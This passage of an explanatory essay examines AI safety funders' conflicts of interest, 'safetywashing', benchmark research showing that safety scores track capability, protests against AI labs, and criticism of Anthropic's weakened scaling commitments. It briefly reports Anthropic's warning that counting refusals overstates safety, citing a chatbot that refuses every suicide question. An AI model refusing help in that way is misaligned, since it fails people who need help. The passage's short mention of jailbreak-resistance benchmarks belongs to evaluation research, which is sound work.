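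Open Philanthropy reasoned that if powerful AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably influence the outcome far more than any group that only studied the risks. It wanted to be closely involved with a leading AI organisation, and thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It based this judgement largely on the views of its technical advisers. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

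Open Philanthropy disclosed all this on the same page. Disclosure lets outsiders take a conflict of interest into account, but it doesn't give a funder independent advice. Nothing suggests that Amodei or Christiano said anything they didn't believe, but they were likely to think that the place where they worked mattered.

Hoffman (2017) objected to the OpenAI grant within weeks, in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He thought that if the money didn't matter much to OpenAI, it must have been getting an endorsement instead. A young engineer worried about AI could now join OpenAI knowing that the main funder of safety work approved of it.

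### Anthropic's first investors

Some of the same people were early investors in Anthropic. In May 2021 the company announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn (Anthropic, 2021). Tallinn co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, took part, as did the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation close to effective altruism. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google with no particular tie to the movement, also invested.

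According to Anthropic, Sam Bankman-Fried led its second funding round, which raised $580 million. He was then the most famous donor in effective altruism and was later convicted of fraud. He and his company supplied about $500 million of that in exchange for non-voting shares.

Tallinn has openly defended his decision. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps at a better price. In his account, they preferred investors like him because they didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to dominate their early strategy. He also argues that the investment is a hedge, because his fortune grows fastest if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work will most need his donations.

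He grants that his critics have a fair point. He discussed the risk of signalling approval with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares before he invested, and he thinks the names of investors who worried about AI may have helped Anthropic recruit. Wei Dai, a computer scientist well known in the rationalist community, turned down a chance to invest because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans and feared that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

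Dai's second reason is relevant to weighing safety advocates' testimony, because people funded by donors who own part of Anthropic may hesitate to criticise the company, even if nobody asks them to keep quiet.

Some early supporters also believed that Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Employees later said that this had been at most its strategy at the time. In an investor pitch that leaked in April 2023, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. People who had recommended jobs there as a way to contribute to safety learned of the pitch from a journalist.

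### The word "safetywashing"

Adam Scholl gave the safety community a name for this in a short LessWrong post, *Safetywashing*, in July 2022. He began with the oil company Chevron, which spent far more on advertising its two-acre butterfly preserve in California than on maintaining it. Environmentalists call this greenwashing. Scholl expected that as more money and prestige went into AI alignment, more people would have a reason to present their projects as safer than they were.

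He didn't think greenwashing was always dishonest or useless. A hotel that asks guests to reuse their towels saves some water, and the manager may sincerely care about rivers, but the hotel also saves on laundry. In the same way, a company can sincerely improve a chatbot's manners and then count the work as progress towards controlling superintelligence. Deciding whether this is safetywashing requires knowing whether the work would help with the danger the company cites.

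### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues tried to measure the problem in a 2024 paper, *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. Several of the researchers, including Dan Hendrycks, worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement in 2023.

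They first gave dozens of language models a single score for general ability. They collected the models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, converted them to a common scale, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. One combination accounted for roughly three quarters of the variation. This is close to the single factor in the research that Scott Alexander cited against Steven Pinker.

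Next they ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, 0 that they were unrelated, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, and ETHICS, which tests whether it can recognise common moral judgements, each had a correlation of around 0.8 with general ability. A developer could therefore improve its results on both simply by training a more capable model. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, had little correlation with general ability. Safety scores on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons had a strong negative correlation with general ability, because more capable models knew more.

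Ren and colleagues recommended that researchers concentrate on safety properties that don't improve automatically as models become more capable. They weren't claiming that the other properties are worthless. A medical chatbot that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer. But if ordinary commercial development will bring that improvement anyway, a donor who wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe should fund something else.

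Some of the agreement between the two rankings may also come from safety work, because the companies with the most capable models tend to employ the most safety staff. To separate the causes, researchers would have to compare models with the same general ability but different amounts of safety training.

Two years later, Anthropic itself warned about weak tests. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* covers a November 2026 post in which the company wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval [evaluation] behind it." Anthropic recommended testing whether a model's answers make harm more or less likely, not just what the model can do. It also warned against using the number of refusals as a measure of safety. A chatbot that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect score but fail everyone who needed help.

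This advice deals with tests that measure the wrong behaviour. Ren and colleagues' complaint also applies to good tests, since a company can measure truthfulness accurately and still take credit for an improvement that came from scale. Companies could remedy this simply by publishing, beside each safety score, the score they would have expected from the model's general ability alone.

### Altman's use of the risk

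In December 2024 a journalist sympathetic to the safety community argued that most technology executives played down the risk of extinction from AI, so a conspiracy to promote the idea was unlikely. One reader accepted much of this but thought it overlooked Altman. The reader wrote that OpenAI had started as an organisation devoted to AI safety, and that Altman had behaved as one would expect of someone who stressed extinction while it brought in funding and support, then dropped the subject when that became more profitable. The reader doubted that this was true of most people who warn of extinction.

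The journalist largely agreed. He thought OpenAI had probably gained more than any other company from talk of extinction. But he guessed that Altman had believed his own warnings in 2015, the year after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, when such views were common among people Altman knew.

Whether Altman believed his warnings or only found them useful hardly matters for a donor who gave money to OpenAI because of the danger.

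### Protesters

Some people who fear AI have turned from advising the companies to obstructing them. PauseAI, which began in 2023, holds demonstrations and asks governments for an international pause. Stop AI breaks the law, though it says it will work only with non-violent activists. It announced that on 21 October 2024 its members would sit in front of the gate of OpenAI's office in San Francisco, and that they would return after each arrest until a court kept them in custody. In September 2025 one of its organisers, Guido Reichstadter, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office.

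Stop AI also planned to use its members' trials, where they would plead necessity, a defence for people who commit a crime to prevent a greater harm. Climate protesters have tried this with mixed results. An organiser said the members would testify about harms already happening as well as extinction, and accused OpenAI of taking people's texts and pictures, wasting energy and generating disinformation. In this group at least, fear of extinction has not replaced the complaints of the AI-ethics critics.

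Stop AI's announcement shows how a sincere warning can go badly wrong. It said in bold red type that AGI had a more than 99% chance of causing human extinction. It also said that experts put the risk at between 14% and 30%. One of the group's own organisers admitted that this range made no sense, because it combined the average from one survey with the median from another, smaller one. A reader who shared some of the group's concerns told the organisers that people would notice only the 99%, and that even among people worried about AI, only a fringe believed it.

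The charge of commercial interest fits these protesters poorly. They receive no investment for their warnings, and they risk a criminal record by protesting. If OpenAI profits when they link it to the end of the world, it does so against their wishes.

### The case against Anthropic

Anthropic has become the main target of this criticism because so many safety advocates trusted it. When Jacob Coxon resigned, he wrote that people there were racing to build superintelligence first. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes him as writing that "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

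Geoffrey Hinton also doubts Anthropic's argument that it should continue in case China gets there first. In November 2026 he told Channel 4 News that it was good that the company at least warned of the dangers, but he asked whether someone worried about AI should join the most careful company and hope it wins, or "just try and slow everything down anyway". He prefers trying to slow everything down. Hinton agrees with Anthropic about the danger, so the company can't answer him by citing evidence of it.

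On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement. At least 80 people had signed it, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. Common Dreams reported that they also said the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it. The signatories were making Scholl's accusation of safetywashing against the company that many of his readers had hoped would be the exception.

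Some signatories were not safety advocates. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) lists Pinker, who thinks most doom scenarios are preposterous, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading voice of effective accelerationism. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Musk's xAI, which competes with Anthropic, also signed, and Hendrycks has advised xAI. People who disagree about whether AI is dangerous can still agree that a company isn't keeping its word. But the number and variety of signatories are not evidence that the danger is real, and an accelerationist may simply be glad to see Anthropic embarrassed.

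The most easily verified complaint concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published plan for managing the risks of more capable models. The 2023 version committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that when Coxon resigned that September, Anthropic responded by citing the same policy and "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Its safeguards may well be stronger than its competitors', but the commitment it removed was the part of the policy that would have made it fall behind them.

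Max Tegmark, who signed the statement, added that Anthropic's leaders warned about self-improving AI in public but boasted "in private" to prospective investors that it gave them an advantage. Anthropic in fact made this claim publicly in its prospectus, which described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. If anything, this strengthens Tegmark's complaint, since Anthropic was presenting the process it calls dangerous as a reason to buy its shares.

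Another dispute concerned a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to a few congressional offices and that reached the press in the autumn. It would have replaced parts of state AI safety law with federal rules. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, said Congress should override state law only in return for a very strong national standard, and compared the idea to federal law on nuclear safety. The draft would have let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model if an independent evaluator's assessment supported it. The blogger Zvi replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft's standard wasn't strong. He accepted that a company may ask for less than everything it wants, but thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic had offered this draft as a template.

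Nathan Calvin, who works for the advocacy group Encode, then listed his reasons for no longer knowing what Anthropic was. They included $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and the abandoned pledge. Amodei answered with his own list, which Zvi summarises in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic had supported SB 53, delayed Mythos, quarrelled with the Department of War, refused to sell to Chinese companies, and filtered biological questions so strictly that it annoyed customers. Amodei admitted that a cynic could find an ulterior motive for each.

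Both lists can be accurate. Anthropic may be the most careful frontier developer and still not careful enough, which is roughly Zvi's view. By the end of November, Amodei was asking Congress to leave states free to pass stricter laws. It is hard to know whether the criticism changed his mind, but it came from people whose opinion Anthropic has always wanted. Cimino had also already promised to revise that part of the draft.

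### Would others have built the same systems?

People who helped these companies usually reply that somebody else would have built the same systems anyway. Nobody can verify this, because nobody can observe a world without OpenAI or Anthropic. The reply also conflates whether others would have built the systems with how soon they would have done so. Others might have taken years longer, and those years are what matter to people who think researchers need time to solve alignment.

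Google's behaviour is the best evidence about timing. In 2017 its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. By 2021 Google had a conversational model, LaMDA, which it announced but didn't open to the public. Its managers treated the matter as an emergency only after ChatGPT appeared. So the leading company in the field could build such a system without help from OpenAI's donors, but was in no hurry to sell one. The journalist Karen Hao has argued that Chinese companies wouldn't have begun the race either.

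Meta's behaviour suggests the opposite. In November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT, it put a language model for scientists called Galactica online, then withdrew it three days later after people ridiculed its false answers. Meta had not relied on the safety community, and one of its next attempts might have succeeded. On this evidence, the public would probably have got a useful chatbot without OpenAI within a few years of 2022, though perhaps not within months.

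The fact that other groups soon copied GPT-2 and GPT-3 is less informative, because they had learned from OpenAI's papers that enlarging a language model was worth the money. To test the claim fairly, historians would need records from before each advance was published. Internal budgets and research proposals from Google, Meta and Baidu would show whether anyone there was about to make the same bet. Such records may yet appear, since lawsuits have already made a good deal of OpenAI's correspondence public.

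The same question arises about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. One critic compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract large investors. With *n* draws, the chance of at least one such model is 1 − 0.99*ⁿ*. OpenAI's non-profit received about $130 million in total donations, enough for 130 draws and a 73% chance of success. Without Open Philanthropy's $30 million, it would have had 100 draws and a 63% chance.

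A defender of the grant, who had gone over the old correspondence with Karnofsky, replied that OpenAI could have found the money elsewhere. Its founders had announced pledges of up to $1 billion. If that money was available, OpenAI would almost certainly have succeeded anyway and gained practically nothing from the grant. The defender thought that if the grant had been refused, OpenAI would most likely have turned to commercial investors sooner. The donors gave only a fraction of the billion, but they might have given more if OpenAI had been short.

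Tallinn's similar claim about Anthropic is more plausible. By 2021 Amodei's team had built GPT-3, which showed what large models could do, and investors have since given enormous sums to other people who left OpenAI. But this defence works better for Tallinn's money than for the founders' labour. Critics say that Amodei's group did much to start the race while still at OpenAI, by scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 and by publishing scaling laws in 2020 that let other companies predict how much better a larger model would be. Very few other teams could have done this work at the time.

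This defence also becomes a problem when successive founders use it. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they didn't trust Google with superintelligence. Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic after losing confidence in OpenAI's leaders. Each group took the existing race as given and added a competitor, which gave the next group a better reason to do the same. Any one founder may truthfully say that the race would have continued without him, even though it exists only because several people reasoned as he did.

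Even if a careful company speeds up the race, it might do enough good to make up for it. As an invented example, if each extra year of preparation lowered the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, and founding the company brought dangerous AI forward by two years, the company would have to lower the chance by more than four points in some other way to reduce the risk overall. Some defenders of Anthropic would say two points a year is too high. They think a little extra time matters very little compared with having people who worry about the danger in charge when it arrives. This disagreement depends on whether alignment researchers can make much progress before they have the dangerous systems to study, which the safety community has debated for years.

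### Influence from the inside

A second reply is that insiders can do useful research and influence what their companies do. One defender argued that if everyone who fears AI refused to work on it, the main result would be laboratories staffed by people who do not fear it. Governments also listen to researchers at frontier developers, who can study models that outsiders never see.

After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar plans, as Anthropic had hoped. But voluntary plans are easy to change. One employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 had listed in advance what would make him quit, including a severe or wilful violation of the policy. After the company removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, other members of LessWrong asked him what would count as a violation if this didn't. Anthropic had followed its own procedure for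 amending the policy, so strictly speaking it had not violated it.

Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board is another disappointing example. Its defender says that Karnofsky encouraged the leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but nobody has publicly identified a decision that he changed. He left the board in 2021. In November 2023 the directors, who included Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Toner then left the board. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they couldn't keep him out when employees and investors wanted him to stay.

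Several insiders gave up on working within the AI companies in 2026. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team and said he wanted "to work from the outside" to keep the public informed, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse As Top Safety Researchers Resign* (2026). David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the one for GPT-6 Astra, resigned in October. Zvi notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson isn't especially worried about extinction. Robinson objected to carelessness about ordinary dangers and argued that people needed to look beyond particular rules and laws to the companies' culture.

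Such resignations are evidence that the people who left had less influence than they wanted. They are weaker evidence about those who stayed, some of whom may be preventing things that the public never hears about. Outsiders mostly learn about the influence of safety staff from people who have lost it. Companies could make that influence easier to judge by publishing safety staff's objections to releases and what executives then decided.
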